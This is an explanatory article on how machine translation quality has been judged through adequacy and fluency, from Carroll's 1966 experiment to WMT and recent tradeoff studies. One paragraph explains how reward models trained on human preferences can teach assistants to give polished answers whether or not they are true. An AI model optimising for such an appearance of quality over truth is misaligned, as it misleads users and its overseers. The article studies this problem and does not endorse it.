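# Adequacy and fluency in machine translation evaluation, and what they teach about judging AI outputs

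## What do adequacy and fluency mean, and why did evaluators separate them?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Its quality is hard to judge because most sentences have many acceptable translations, and no answer key lists them all. Since the 1960s, evaluators have asked people, and later programs, to score two qualities. Adequacy is how much of the source text's meaning the translation conveys. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the translation is in its own language, which a reader can judge without seeing the source. Adequacy is also called fidelity or accuracy, and the terms intelligibility and naturalness mean something similar to fluency.

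Take the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which a human translator might render as "We don't speak Italian". Suppose two systems produce these versions:

- Candidate A: "We not speak Italian"
- Candidate B: "We do speak Italian"

Candidate A is in bad English but conveys the message, including the "not", while Candidate B is in faultless English but states the opposite of the source. A hotel clerk who reads A will look for an interpreter, but one who reads B will start talking in Italian. Anyone can see that A is faulty, but a reader can find the error in B only by comparing it with the Italian or a trustworthy translation of it.

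*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version of B's case, in which an imaginary system ignores its input and prints a random passage of natural text. Its output would be perfectly fluent but useless as a translation.

Miller and Beebe-Center (1956), in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, thought that translations should be judged by how well they preserve exact meaning. But meaning had no accepted definition, so they looked for more modest procedures with clearer definitions, such as asking several competent judges for their opinion.

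### Carroll's experiment for the ALPAC report

Ten years later John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist, turned that kind of opinion into a measurement. Carroll was one of seven scientists on the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government had asked to assess progress in the field. The committee's sceptical 1966 report led to deep cuts in funding. In an appendix to the report, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), Carroll named two major characteristics of a translation, its intelligibility and its fidelity to the sense of the original. He called them conceptually independent, meaning that a translation could be easy to understand but wrong.

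Carroll's 1966 journal article of the same title, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, gives the full design and an argument for using human opinion at all. Carroll reasoned that if some count of words measured quality directly, developers could presumably use the same count to produce the translations, and testing them with it would be circular. Developers have since used quality measures in roughly this way.

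The test material came from a Soviet book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. Carroll had six English translations of it, three by humans (one published and two done quickly) and three by machine. Carroll drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all, and shuffled them so that raters saw each one without its context. No rater saw the same sentence in two translations.

Raters scored intelligibility on a nine-point scale with a description for each point. A sentence rated 9 reads like ordinary text. A sentence rated 5 conveys its general idea only after considerable study, and one rated 1 can't be understood however long the reader studies it. To build the scale, Carroll sorted about two hundred sentences into nine piles that seemed equally far apart in intelligibility, then wrote a description of each pile.

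Fidelity was harder to ask about, and Carroll measured it indirectly. Raters first took what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original and scored how informative it was by comparison. A low score meant that the original added nothing, so the translation had conveyed the meaning well. A high score meant a poor translation, and Carroll told raters always to give a 9, the worst mark, when the original completely changed or reversed the meaning they had taken from the translation. Raters gave a 0 when the translation had added something that made the passage clearer.

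On these scales, candidate B would presumably earn a 9 for intelligibility, because it is perfectly clear, and a 9 for informativeness, because it is as unfaithful as a translation can be. Candidate A might get a 1 or 2 for informativeness and a 7 or 8 for intelligibility, since Carroll was asking mainly about ease of understanding. Fluency in today's sense is stricter about grammar, so A would score worse on it.

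Two groups of eighteen people rated the translations. The first group were Harvard undergraduates with high verbal test scores, a science background and no Russian. The second group read Russian well, and several of them translated scientific Russian for a living. Both groups first read the translations on their own and scored their intelligibility, timing each sentence with a stopwatch. They then saw each translation with a second sentence beneath it, which was the Russian original for the Russian readers and, in place of the original, another English translation for the students.

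Evaluators now call that second English version a reference, meaning a translation, usually human, against which they compare a machine's output. A rater who can't read the source language can judge adequacy only by comparing the output with a reference, so any mistakes in the reference carry over into the rater's judgments. Carroll first planned to use the published translation as the reference, but found questionable and possibly misleading renderings in it and hired two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages to make a better one. Carroll never asked the Russian readers to rate the new version, so strictly speaking, the students' scores measure agreement with the specialists' translation.

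One sentence from the experiment closely resembles the Italian example. The specialists translated the Russian as saying that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation and one machine translation are shown below, each with its score for intelligibility (higher is better) and then informativeness (lower is better).

| Translation | Raters without Russian | Russian readers |
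|---|---|---|
| Human: "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton" | 8.33 / 5.67 | 7.67 / 4.33 |
| Machine: "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine" | 7.00 / 2.00 | 8.00 / 2.33 |

The human translator turned "not every machine" into something like "no machine", in presentable English. The machine translation kept the meaning but dropped an article. Students who had only the translation found the wrong version clearer, and marked it down for fidelity once they had seen the reference. Each figure averages only three raters' scores, so the table illustrates the split but proves nothing about raters in general. Such sentences were also exceptions. When scores were averaged over whole translations, the two scales were almost perfectly correlated.

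The raters without Russian agreed with one another more closely than the experts did. But the groups differed in more than their knowledge of Russian, because Carroll had picked the students for verbal ability and scientific interests, and had told the Russian readers to draw on their Russian as ingeniously as they could to work out what a sentence meant. Within both groups, raters disagreed more about informativeness, which measured whether the meaning had survived, than about intelligibility. Carroll estimated that the variance from raters and other noise was about twice as large on the informativeness scale.

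### The DARPA evaluations

The pairing of adequacy and fluency comes from a programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (called ARPA for part of the 1990s), began in 1991. The agency was funding three very different research systems. IBM's Candide used statistics to translate French, Pangloss used stored linguistic and world knowledge to help translate Spanish, and Dragon Systems' Lingstat helped non-experts translate Japanese into English. The evaluators needed a test that was fair to all three.

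The ARPA evaluators began in 1992 with two methods and soon abandoned both in their original form. One was a reading comprehension test. Professional translators put English newspaper articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back, and English speakers answered multiple-choice questions on the result. This allowed every system to be tested on the same articles. But *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) explains that when readers got a question wrong, nobody could tell whether the system had lost the information or the professional translator had already changed it.

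The other method was a quality panel, in which three professional translators for each language pair graded the output as though a human had written it, using a scheme modelled on the US government's own. White and colleagues at the contractor PRC found it very hard to bring enough experts together for a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree. The mach  ine output also contained so many errors, of such odd kinds, that the organisers had to change the grading limits, and so lost much of the benefit of using an established scheme.

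The DARPA evaluators adopted adequacy and fluency ratings as the replacement, largely for practical reasons. Carroll had separated two qualities because they seemed logically distinct, but the DARPA evaluators needed to do without translators, and splitting the panel's work in two made that possible. Any literate English speaker, even one who knows no French, can judge whether a sentence is good English and whether the machine's version contains the content of a professional translation.

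*Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) reports the trial run, in which nine people who knew only English rated outputs left over from 1992. The panel had needed 26 minutes per passage, while rating a passage on five-point scales took 11 minutes for adequacy and four for fluency. The new ratings also separated the systems better, as measured by an F-ratio, which divides the variance between the systems' average scores by the typical variance within one system's scores. A high F-ratio means that real differences stand out from the noise. It was 2.15 for the panel, 4.14 for adequacy and 3.30 for fluency. The evaluators suspected that the references in this trial added noise because they came from non-professional translators, and they used professional translators in later evaluations.

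*Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes how raters scored translations in the 1993 round. Eleven native speakers of American English first scored each sentence for fluency from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a perfectly formed English sentence. For adequacy, they compared two texts side by side. The expert translation was on the left, divided into bracketed fragments of roughly 5 to 20 words, and the version under test was on the right, in ordinary paragraphs. Raters looked for each fragment's meaning in the text on the right and gave a 5 if it was completely there, or a 1 if it was absent or almost incomprehensible. A comprehension test came last, this time using articles originally written in a foreign language.

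In the results, two systems ranked in opposite order on fluency and adequacy. Candide, working without human help, beat the commercial French system Systran on fluency, .580 to .540 on a scale that runs up to 1. It lost on adequacy, .670 to .743, and on comprehension, .729 to .813. An evaluator who judged only fluency would have picked the system that conveyed less of the original meaning.

White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, states the programme's definitions most clearly. Adequacy is the extent to which the content of a text comes across "regardless of the quality of the English in the output". Fluency is how much the translation reads like good English, whether or not the information is correct. White calls the comprehension test "informativeness", a name Carroll had used for a different measure. Carroll's raters scored how much the original added to the translation,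 whereas White's answered six questions about the translation.

The organisers knew that one judgement could influence another. In January 1994, thirty evaluators each completed a book of 16 passages in a single day, making 769 judgements on average. They saw every passage three times, once for each measure. By August the organisers had changed the books so that an evaluator saw different texts in each part. White, O'Connell and O'Mara wanted to prevent halo effects, in which an evaluator remembers giving a text good marks and keeps giving them. This is one way fluent prose could raise a score for meaning.

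Averaging can hide a serious error. In 1994 the evaluators converted each judgement *j* from the five-point scale to (*j* − 1)/4, so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1, and took the mean over a passage. A passage had about 30 fragments, so a system that lost the meaning of one fragment entirely but translated the rest perfectly would still score about .97 for adequacy. If the lost fragment was "we don't speak Italian", or a warning not to exceed a dose, it would matter much more to the reader than the other 29.

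### The five-point scales of the Linguistic Data Consortium

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an organisation in Philadelphia that collects and distributes language data, developed the version that became standard. It started from the 1993 specifications while supporting a later DARPA programme on Arabic and Chinese. *Corpus Support for Machine Translation at LDC* (Ma and Cieri, 2006) defines adequacy as how much of the reference's meaning the translation also expresses, and fluency as how good the English is.

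| Score | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

At least two judges scored each translation. Each judge first saw a segment, usually a sentence, by itself and rated its fluency. Then the reference appeared underneath, and the judge rated adequacy. A bilingual linguist had chosen that reference as the best of several human translations, and it replaced the source text, which the judge never consulted. The consortium strongly encouraged judges to work as fast as they comfortably could.

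Candidate B easily earns a 5 for fluency, but its adequacy is harder to score. "We do speak Italian" has the right people, activity and language, and lacks only the negation. A judge who considers how the sentence will be used will say that it conveys none of the meaning, while one who takes "how much" literally and counts the pieces could defend a 3 or even a 4. Carroll had settled the matter by requiring the worst mark for any reversal. The consortium's five words don't settle it, because they describe meaning as a quantity, and a contradiction has no obvious place on such a scale. Whether B gets a low adequacy score therefore depends partly on how the judge reads the question, even if its fluency doesn't sway the judge.

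The scales spread to WMT, now the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks compare translation systems and the methods of scoring them. It began as a workshop, and the organisers first added human judging in 2006. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes that evaluation. The organisers had no money for judges, so they asked the competing teams to score the translations and barred them from scoring their own institution's systems. Volunteers gave about 180 hours. They saw five systems' versions of a sentence together and had only the labels on the two scales to guide them. Individual judges' average marks for adequacy ranged from 2.56 to 4.13, though they had not all scored the same systems. The meaning of a mark also shifted from sentence to sentence. Koehn and Monz observed that judges tended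 to use the numbers to rank the five versions against each other, so a translation marked 4 among poor ones might be far worse than one marked 4 among good ones.

A year later, WMT's judges chose languages they were proficient in and saw both the source sentence and the reference on screen. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes this layout for every type of judgement, including fluency. Showing the source fixed one weakness of the earlier designs, because a judge who reads it can catch an error in the reference. But the layout also removed a safeguard used by Carroll, the DARPA evaluators and the LDC, who had all asked judges to rate the English before, or separately from, the adequacy comparison, so that knowing the right answer could not influence the rating.

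### Scoring by machine, and checking the scores

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a developer who changes a system every day cannot wait for them, so developers use metrics, which are automatic methods of scoring translations. The oldest metrics in common use, such as BLEU, match strings of words against a reference. Learned metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. Some metrics use only the source and the output, without a reference, which researchers call quality estimation (QE). Evaluators can also prompt a large language model to score or compare outputs, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

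Researchers test whether a metric is trustworthy by comparing its scores or rankings with human ones, which is called meta-evaluation. At the segment level, they check whether the metric scores single sentences or passages as people do. At the system level, they check whether it ranks whole translation systems correctly by their average scores. Ranking systems is usually easier, because errors on individual sentences tend to cancel out.

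A common measure of how well a metric agrees with human judges is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two sets of scores rise and fall together. Another is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the judges. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so a metric that orders 36 of them as people do has a pairwise accuracy of 80%. A soft version also compares the statistical confidence of the metric's ranking of each pair with that of the human ranking. All of these measures depend on the quality of the human ratings. WMT's ratings have changed a good deal since 2007, and many now come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error with a type and a severity, and the score is calculated from those marks.

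Something similar happens with AI assistants such as chatbots. Their developers collect human preferences between answers, train a reward model on them, and use that model's scores to train the assistant. If people choose answers for their polish rather than their truth, the reward model can learn to score answers the same way, and the assistant can learn to produce polished answers whether or not they are true. The problem is worse when people cannot check the answers at all. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. An English speaker who has candidate B but knows no Italian faces a small version of this problem.

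Judges of all these kinds, human and automatic, are often said to reward fluency over correctness. In the Italian example, that would mean preferring B to A. A judge who sees only the English will very likely do so, and this is hardly a fault, because nothing in the English counts against B. It is worth testing whether a judge who has the source or a good reference, and who has been asked about meaning, still gives the more fluent sentence the better mark.

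## Are adequacy and fluency two qualities or one?

"We do speak Italian" proves that a translation can have one quality without the other, but evaluators might still not need two scales. If good systems nearly always do well on both qualities, and raters can't keep the two apart in practice, the second scale adds work but little information. Much of the evidence from the first forty years suggested that this was the case.

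Carroll's two scales were so closely related that a translation's average intelligibility and average informativeness added up to about 10. A translation that scored 8 for intelligibility would score about 2 for informativeness, where lower is better. Carroll concluded that evaluators could skip the comparison with the original and ask able readers how intelligible the English was. Carroll estimated that 36 random sentences with three ratings each would give an average with a standard error of about .17 on the nine-point scale.

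That was easily precise enough for the translations of the day. In the ALPAC appendix, Carroll lists the students' average intelligibility ratings as 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine ones. But these ratings fall into two groups, with the human translations at the top of the scale and the machine translations in the middle. Any two measures that put human translations well above the machine translations of 1966 would correlate highly across these six translations.

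Carroll also warned that single sentences could differ greatly from this pattern. One machine-translated question was about what level of automation confers "a right to call the given mechanism by an automatic device". The students gave it 5.33 for intelligibility but 1.00 for informativeness, meaning that the original added nothing to the translation, so its total was 6.33. The human translation that turned "not every machine" into something like "no machine" had a total of 14. Such cases cancelled out over a long text. They wouldn't cancel out if a translator was consistently clear but unfaithful, so Carroll advised evaluators to keep both scales and check how far the total was from 10.

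The DARPA evaluations supplied far more data. In *Predicting Intelligibility from Fidelity in MT Evaluation*, White (2001) sorted the 1,800 translations from the 1994 round by adequacy and plotted their fluency scores, then sorted them by fluency and plotted their adequacy scores. Each score tended to rise with the other, though with "wild variation along the way". Translations with high fluency also had high adequacy, but those with high adequacy did not always have high fluency. So in 1994, garbled but faithful output like "We not speak Italian" was more common than smooth output with the wrong meaning.

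By 2007 the organisers of WMT doubted that the distinction was worth keeping. Callison-Burch and colleagues wrote that people seemed to have a hard time separating the two aspects, and that the distinction might be false. Their evidence was that the two scales put systems in much the same order. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

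ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. When five systems translated German news into English, the two scales put the same systems first, fourth and fifth but swapped the second and third, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or .90. Across twelve combinations of language direction and text type, the correlation ranged from .71 to 1.00.

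Figures like these may arise because judges let one score influence the other, which would be likely enough when both questions appear with the source and reference already in view. They may also arise because systems that are better at conveying meaning are better at writing sentences too. In the German example, the system in last place for adequacy scored .278, while the next worst scored .459. It was also last for fluency, and a judge who separated the two qualities perfectly would presumably have put it last on both. A correlation between whole systems therefore cannot show whether judges confused the two qualities or some systems were worse at both.

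### From two scales to one ranking

The organisers also complained that judges disagreed with one another. In 2007 Callison-Burch and colleagues asked more than 100 people for three kinds of judgement. The judges scored translations for fluency and adequacy, ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, and ranked translations of a single highlighted phrase. Forty per cent of the items came from a pool shared by all judges, so the organisers could check whether different people gave the same answer. One item in ten appeared twice for the same judge.

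The organisers measured agreement with kappa, which discounts the matches that guesswork would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that judges always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by guessing. Two people who pick numbers from 1 to 5 at random will match one time in five on average. The judges gave a translation the same fluency score 40% of the time, so kappa was (.40 − .20)/(1 − .20), or .25. In a ranking, each pair of translations has three possible outcomes (better, worse or tied), so chance agreement is one in three.

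| Task | Agreement between judges | Chance agreement | Kappa between judges | Kappa for one judge, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | .400 | .200 | .250 | .537 |
| Adequacy, 1 to 5 | .380 | .200 | .226 | .468 |
| Fluency scores read as a ranking | .520 | .333 | .281 | .535 |
| Adequacy scores read as a ranking | .538 | .333 | .307 | .544 |
| Ranking sentences | .582 | .333 | .373 | .623 |
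| Ranking phrases | .693 | .333 | .540 | .738 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a kappa between .21 and .40 is "fair". Agreement between judges on the two scales barely reaches that level, and a single judge who saw the same item again was only moderately consistent. Callison-Burch and colleagues described the agreement on sentence ranking as moderate, but at .373 it is also only fair. A score from 1 to 5 offers more ways to disagree than a choice between better, worse and tied, and this version of kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. The organisers therefore also converted the scores into rankings, which raised the kappas to .281 and .307. Ranking sentences directly still produced higher agreement, but not by much.

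Ranking was also quicker. Judges took an average of 26 seconds to score a sentence for fluency and adequacy, 20 seconds to rank it, and 11 seconds to rank a phrase. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that ranking should replace the two scales. According to *Manual Metrics*, an online survey of research on the subject, Vilar and colleagues argued at the same 2007 workshop for comparing systems in pairs, also because judges agreed more that way. WMT replaced the scales with ranking.

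These were sensible reasons for running a less demanding evaluation, but they have little bearing on whether adequacy and fluency are one quality, since people can disagree about two different things. The new task also left open which of the two the judges were ranking by, because the instructions asked them to order the sentences from "Best to Worst" without defining best. The organisers collected all the judgements side by side that year, so the rankings can be compared with the separate scores. In their correlation tables, the sentence rankings put systems in an order closer to the fluency order in nine of the twelve combinations and closer to the adequacy order in two, with one tie. Each combination had only five to eight systems, so a swap between two neighbours could tip the comparison, and the average correlations are close (about .83 for fluency and .79 for adequacy). The result therefore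 only hints that judges leaned towards fluency. Later years had no separate scores, so the check could not be repeated.

A ranking also doesn't record how much better one translation is than the next. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) explored continuous scales instead of scales with a few fixed points. Their approach became Direct Assessment, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and moves a slider between 0 and 100. In a later journal article, they reported that the method was substantially better at finding statistically significant differences between systems.

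In *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) recommended the slider to the WMT organisers mostly because it took less time. Its results correlated highly with those from ranking, but ranking took about eight hours of annotation per system, while 500 slider judgements took about two and a half. WMT tried the method in 2016 and used it for the official ranking in its translation task in 2017, according to *Human evaluation metrics*, an online guide from Machine Translate. Depending on the version, raters see the source, a reference, or only the output.

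WMT had gone from two numbers per translation to none and then to one. In 2022 it combined the slider with a similar scheme called Scalar Quality Metrics, but still asked for a single number. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) object that this number mixes meaning with grammar. They argue that the high correlations between the two, which made mixing them seem harmless, came from comparing the wrong things.

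### Simpson's paradox

A translator chooses among ways of rendering a given text, however easy or hard that text is. Lim and colleagues therefore asked whether accuracy (their term for adequacy) and fluency rise together among translations of the same sentence. They first define both qualities as probabilities.

Fluency is p(*y*), the probability of the translation *y* as text in its own language, whatever the source *x* was. Accuracy is p(*x*|*y*), the probability of the source given the translation, which can be thought of as how likely a translator working backwards from *y* would be to arrive at *x*. If the source is "Non parliamo italiano", the translation "We do speak Italian" has a high p(*y*) but a low p(*x*|*y*), because a translator working back from it would be unlikely to write the source. "We not speak Italian" has a low p(*y*) but a high p(*x*|*y*).

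Bayes' theorem connects these two quantities to p(*y*|*x*), the probability of the translation given the source, which is what a translation system tries to make high. In logarithms, so that products become sums, it gives:

log p(*x*|*y*) + log p(*y*) = log p(*y*|*x*) + log p(*x*)

The left-hand side is accuracy plus fluency. For a single source, log p(*x*) is constant. If a competent translator considers only good candidates, whose p(*y*|*x*) is close to the maximum and therefore roughly equal, the whole right-hand side is roughly constant, so a candidate that gains accuracy must lose about as much fluency. Across different sources the right-hand side can vary, so accuracy and fluency can rise or fall together.

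Part of this trade-off comes from selection. Once the translator discards the candidates that are poor on both counts, the rest tend to be strong on one and weaker on the other. To see how much depended on this, Lim and colleagues ran a simulation in which lists of random numbers stood in for sentences, with 10,000 candidates for each source. Most sources showed a trade-off when only the best tenth of candidates were kept. Most still did when all were kept, though more weakly, except in the simplest version, which used one number per sentence.

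An invented example shows how the trade-off between adequacy and fluency can be hidden. Three translators each translate an easy sentence and a hard one, and a judge scores every translation out of 100 for adequacy and again for fluency.

| Source | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Literal | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | Middling | 85 | 85 |
| Easy | Free | 80 | 90 |
| Hard | Literal | 50 | 40 |
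| Hard | Middling | 45 | 45 |
| Hard | Free | 40 | 50 |

Within each source, fluency falls by one point for every point that accuracy rises, so the correlation is −1. Pooling all six translations gives a correlation of +0.92. Both qualities average 65, and every translation of the easy sentence scores above that on both, while every translation of the hard sentence scores below it on both. In the sum used to calculate the correlation, this gap between the sources contributes +2,400 and the trade-off within them contributes −100. Dividing the total of 2,300 by the overall spread of 2,500 gives 0.92. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Both correlations are correct, but the positive one mainly reflects which sentence was harder, while the negative one describes the choice the translators faced.

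Lim and colleagues found a milder version in real translations. One of their examples is the English sentence "I issued you a refund of the book", with German translations rated out of 25 for accuracy and for fluency. A translation that uses "gab" ("gave") scores 23.0 for accuracy and 25.0 for fluency. Another uses "stellte ... aus", which matches "issued" but in a tense that belongs to formal writing, and scores 25.0 for accuracy and 23.0 for fluency. A third uses the same verb in the more conversational perfect tense and scores 24.3 for accuracy and 24.7 for fluency.

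For the wider test, Lim and colleagues used three collections: 15 studies covering 13 language pairs, a corpus of translations by learners, and machine translations from WMT. They kept only sources with at least four different translations and estimated the probabilities with NLLB-200, a neural translation model. In all three collections, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated for most individual sources. When they pooled the sources, the correlations turned positive, at .63, .69 and .68. Sentence length must account for some of that reversal, because a long sentence has a lower probability than a short one even if both are idiomatic.

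Human ratings are a better test, but the evidence from them is weaker. Only the learner corpus and the WMT data had them. The ratings were based on marked errors. Each translation started with 25 points for adequacy and 25 for fluency, and lost 5 points on the relevant scale for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Most sources again showed a negative correlation, and in both collections the pattern differed significantly from that of randomly shuffled scores. When the ratings were pooled across sources, the correlation became positive in the WMT data (.39) but stayed slightly negative in the learner corpus (−.085). Lim and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since well over half the sentences had full marks on each scale.

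The sentences with a strong trade-off in the model's probabilities were not the ones with a strong trade-off in the human ratings. The correlation between the two was .003 in one collection and .022 in the other, so the probabilities can't replace human judgement here. Some of the trade-off in the ratings may also come from how annotators classify errors. If one annotator marks an awkward word in one translation as an accuracy error, and another marks the same fault in a second translation as a fluency error, the translations lose points on different scales and appear to show a trade-off. The human data support a real but modest conflict between adequacy and fluency among translations of the same sentence, but they don't show which sentences will have it.

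### A limit on accuracy and naturalness

Lim and colleagues describe existing translations. Flamich and colleagues ask whether any system could be as accurate as possible and perfectly natural at once. They argue that this is almost never possible, a conclusion that depends on how they define the two qualities.

They measure accuracy with any metric that compares a translation with the source, a reference or both, and gives its best score to a translation with the same meaning. A system's accuracy is its average score over source texts. Both BLEU and COMET qualify, so "accuracy" here means whatever the chosen metric measures, which for a metric like COMET probably includes some fluency.

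Naturalness, as they define it, is a property of a system's whole output, not of any one sentence. The definition compares a large collection of the system's translations, without their sources, to a collection of texts that people originally wrote in the target language. The system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell which collection a text came from, and its naturalness falls as the statistical distance between the two collections grows. By this definition, the imaginary system that ignores its input would be perfectly natural.

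The argument then has three steps.

1. **The most accurate system is unlikely to be perfectly natural.** Its translations form some particular pile, and it is perfectly natural only if the native pile happens to match. Flamich and colleagues insist that the standard of natural English must not depend on the language one is translating from, or English would have one standard for translations from German and another for translations from Japanese. With the native pile chosen independently, an exact match would be a coincidence.
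2. **Demanding more naturalness can never raise the best possible accuracy.** Let A(*N*) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at *N* or above. Raising *N* only removes systems from consideration, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of a larger set that contains it. So A(*N*) either stays level or falls as *N* rises.
3. **The curve bends outwards.** Suppose one system has accuracy 90 and naturalness 60, and another has 70 and 90. Toss a coin for each source text to decide which system translates it. The mixture's accuracy is exactly 80. Its naturalness is at least 75, provided that mixing two piles never takes them further from the native pile than their average distance, which is true of many common measures. The best accuracy available at 75 is therefore at least 80, and so the curve never sags below a straight line between two of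 its points.

The second and third steps make up the formal theorem, which would hold even if the curve were flat and there were no trade-off. The conflict comes from the first step, which is an argument about what is likely and depends on keeping the native pile separate from the translation data. If one accepts that argument, the curve must drop somewhere, and because it bends outwards, it keeps dropping from there on. Near the most accurate system, a small gain in accuracy loses a lot of naturalness, and near the most natural system, a small gain in naturalness loses a lot of accuracy.

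Flamich and colleagues also consider comparing a system's output with human translations instead of native text. They prove that a conflict remains whenever a source has more than one possible translation. In that case, no metric can guarantee that its top-scoring system will reproduce the variety of human translations and keep doing so after any small change in the mix of texts.

The definition of naturalness can penalize a system for the topics of its source texts. Hungarian news is largely about Hungary, so a critic could identify a set of flawless translations from Hungarian by how often they mention Budapest. The system would then lose naturalness for translating its sources faithfully. Some of the conflict in the theorem may come from such differences in topic, which few readers would call a lack of fluency.

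A more familiar example is the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", which means that my teacher, a woman, is nice. "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. The theorem doesn't quantify such losses, but Flamich and colleagues expect them to be mild between close languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and worse between distant ones, such as German and Japanese.

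### Where real systems stand

To see what the curve might look like, Flamich and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT24 test set. They scored accuracy with COMET and, separately, with chrF, a metric that matches strings of characters. They scored naturalness by the probability that another language model gave to the German. They then picked the best candidate for each sentence under many weightings of accuracy and naturalness. The results formed a falling curve that bent outwards, as the theorem requires, but picking candidates by a weighted sum produces a curve of that shape from almost any set. The existence of a curve is more informative than its shape, because it means that the most accurate candidates were often not the most natural ones.

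All the systems entered in WMT24 fell below this curve, and those that human judges preferred were closer to it. Flamich and colleagues also plotted the systems using errors marked by people, for English into German, English into Spanish and Japanese into Chinese. Adequacy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems but diverged among the strongest, most clearly for German and Chinese. Unbabel's system, for instance, had led on the automatic metrics and had strong adequacy, but its fluency was weaker and judges preferred other entries.

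Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because Flamich and colleagues highlight the systems that no rival beats on both qualities. If one of these systems is more adequate than another, it must be less fluent. The plots do show that where several systems share the lead, none is best at both. The pattern also depends on how errors are classified. Flamich and colleagues count an inappropriate technical term as a fluency error in the German and Chinese data, whereas Lim and colleagues count terminology under accuracy. That choice alone could move a system that often picks the wrong term from one side of the plot to the other.

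A(*N*) is a ceiling, so a translator well below it can improve both adequacy and fluency at once. The theorem forces a trade-off only when the easy repairs have run out. Correcting "We not speak Italian" to "We don't speak Italian" makes the sentence more fluent without losing meaning, and correcting "We do speak Italian" to "We don't speak Italian" restores the meaning without losing fluency. Most of the systems in the evaluations of 1966, 1994 and 2007 were presumably well below the ceiling, which would explain why their adequacy and fluency scores rose and fell together.

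It is hard to tell how close a given system is to that point, because nobody can compute the curve for human judgements and the simulated curve is too optimistic. The simulation takes the best of 1,024 attempts separately for every sentence, which makes real systems look further from the limit than they are.

### What a single score leaves out

If accuracy and fluency count equally, the three translations of the easy sentence all average 85, even though they differ by up to ten points on each quality. Giving accuracy 60% of the weight puts the literal version ahead of the free one by 86 to 84, and giving fluency 60% reverses those scores. A rater who gives an overall score on a slider applies some such weighting without having to state it, so two raters who see the same strengths and faults can still rank the translations in opposite orders.

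How much weight to give adequacy and fluency depends on what the translation is for. Lim and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more in a legal text and that fluency may matter more in informal conversation. They propose that raters score the two separately again, as WMT did in 2016, which would cost less than marking every error. Flamich and colleagues propose plotting systems on two axes instead of ranking them by one number.

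Without separate scores, an evaluator has only the pooled correlation, which can mislead. Someone who saw only the +0.92 might decide, as Carroll nearly did, that fluency ratings were enough to measure both qualities. Those ratings would correctly show that the hard sentence had come out worse than the easy one. But anyone who used them to choose among the three translations of either sentence would pick the least accurate one both times. To justify using fluency ratings alone, the evaluator would need to find that accuracy and fluency rise together among outputs for the same input.

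## When do people accept a fluent translation that is wrong?

A reader who sees only the mistranslation "We do speak Italian" has no reason to doubt it. More worryingly, Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested 89 people and found that their trust in the system hardly fell after they saw a correct translation. Martindale and Carpuat also mention that in October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

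### Trust after a misleading translation

The participants, all adults in the United States, read five passages of translated news that supposedly came from one system. Everyone saw the same fluent, accurate translations for the first three passages and the last. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw a misleading one, which read well but gave the wrong meaning. Systems entered in WMT in 2016 produced all three versions from the same text, so differences in topic could not affect the result.

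Participants first read each machine translation by itself, rated their trust in it and in the system, and answered a question about what it meant. They then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. In the misleading group, Martindale and Carpuat kept only the participants whose answer matched the mistranslation, so everyone in that group had understood the wrong meaning before seeing the right one.

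Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after participants saw the disfluent passage. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the control group. Trust in the misleading passage itself averaged 3.00 before participants saw the human translation and 3.11 afterwards. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust more than the disfluent one. In an earlier face-recognition experiment, people had lost more trust in a computer after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

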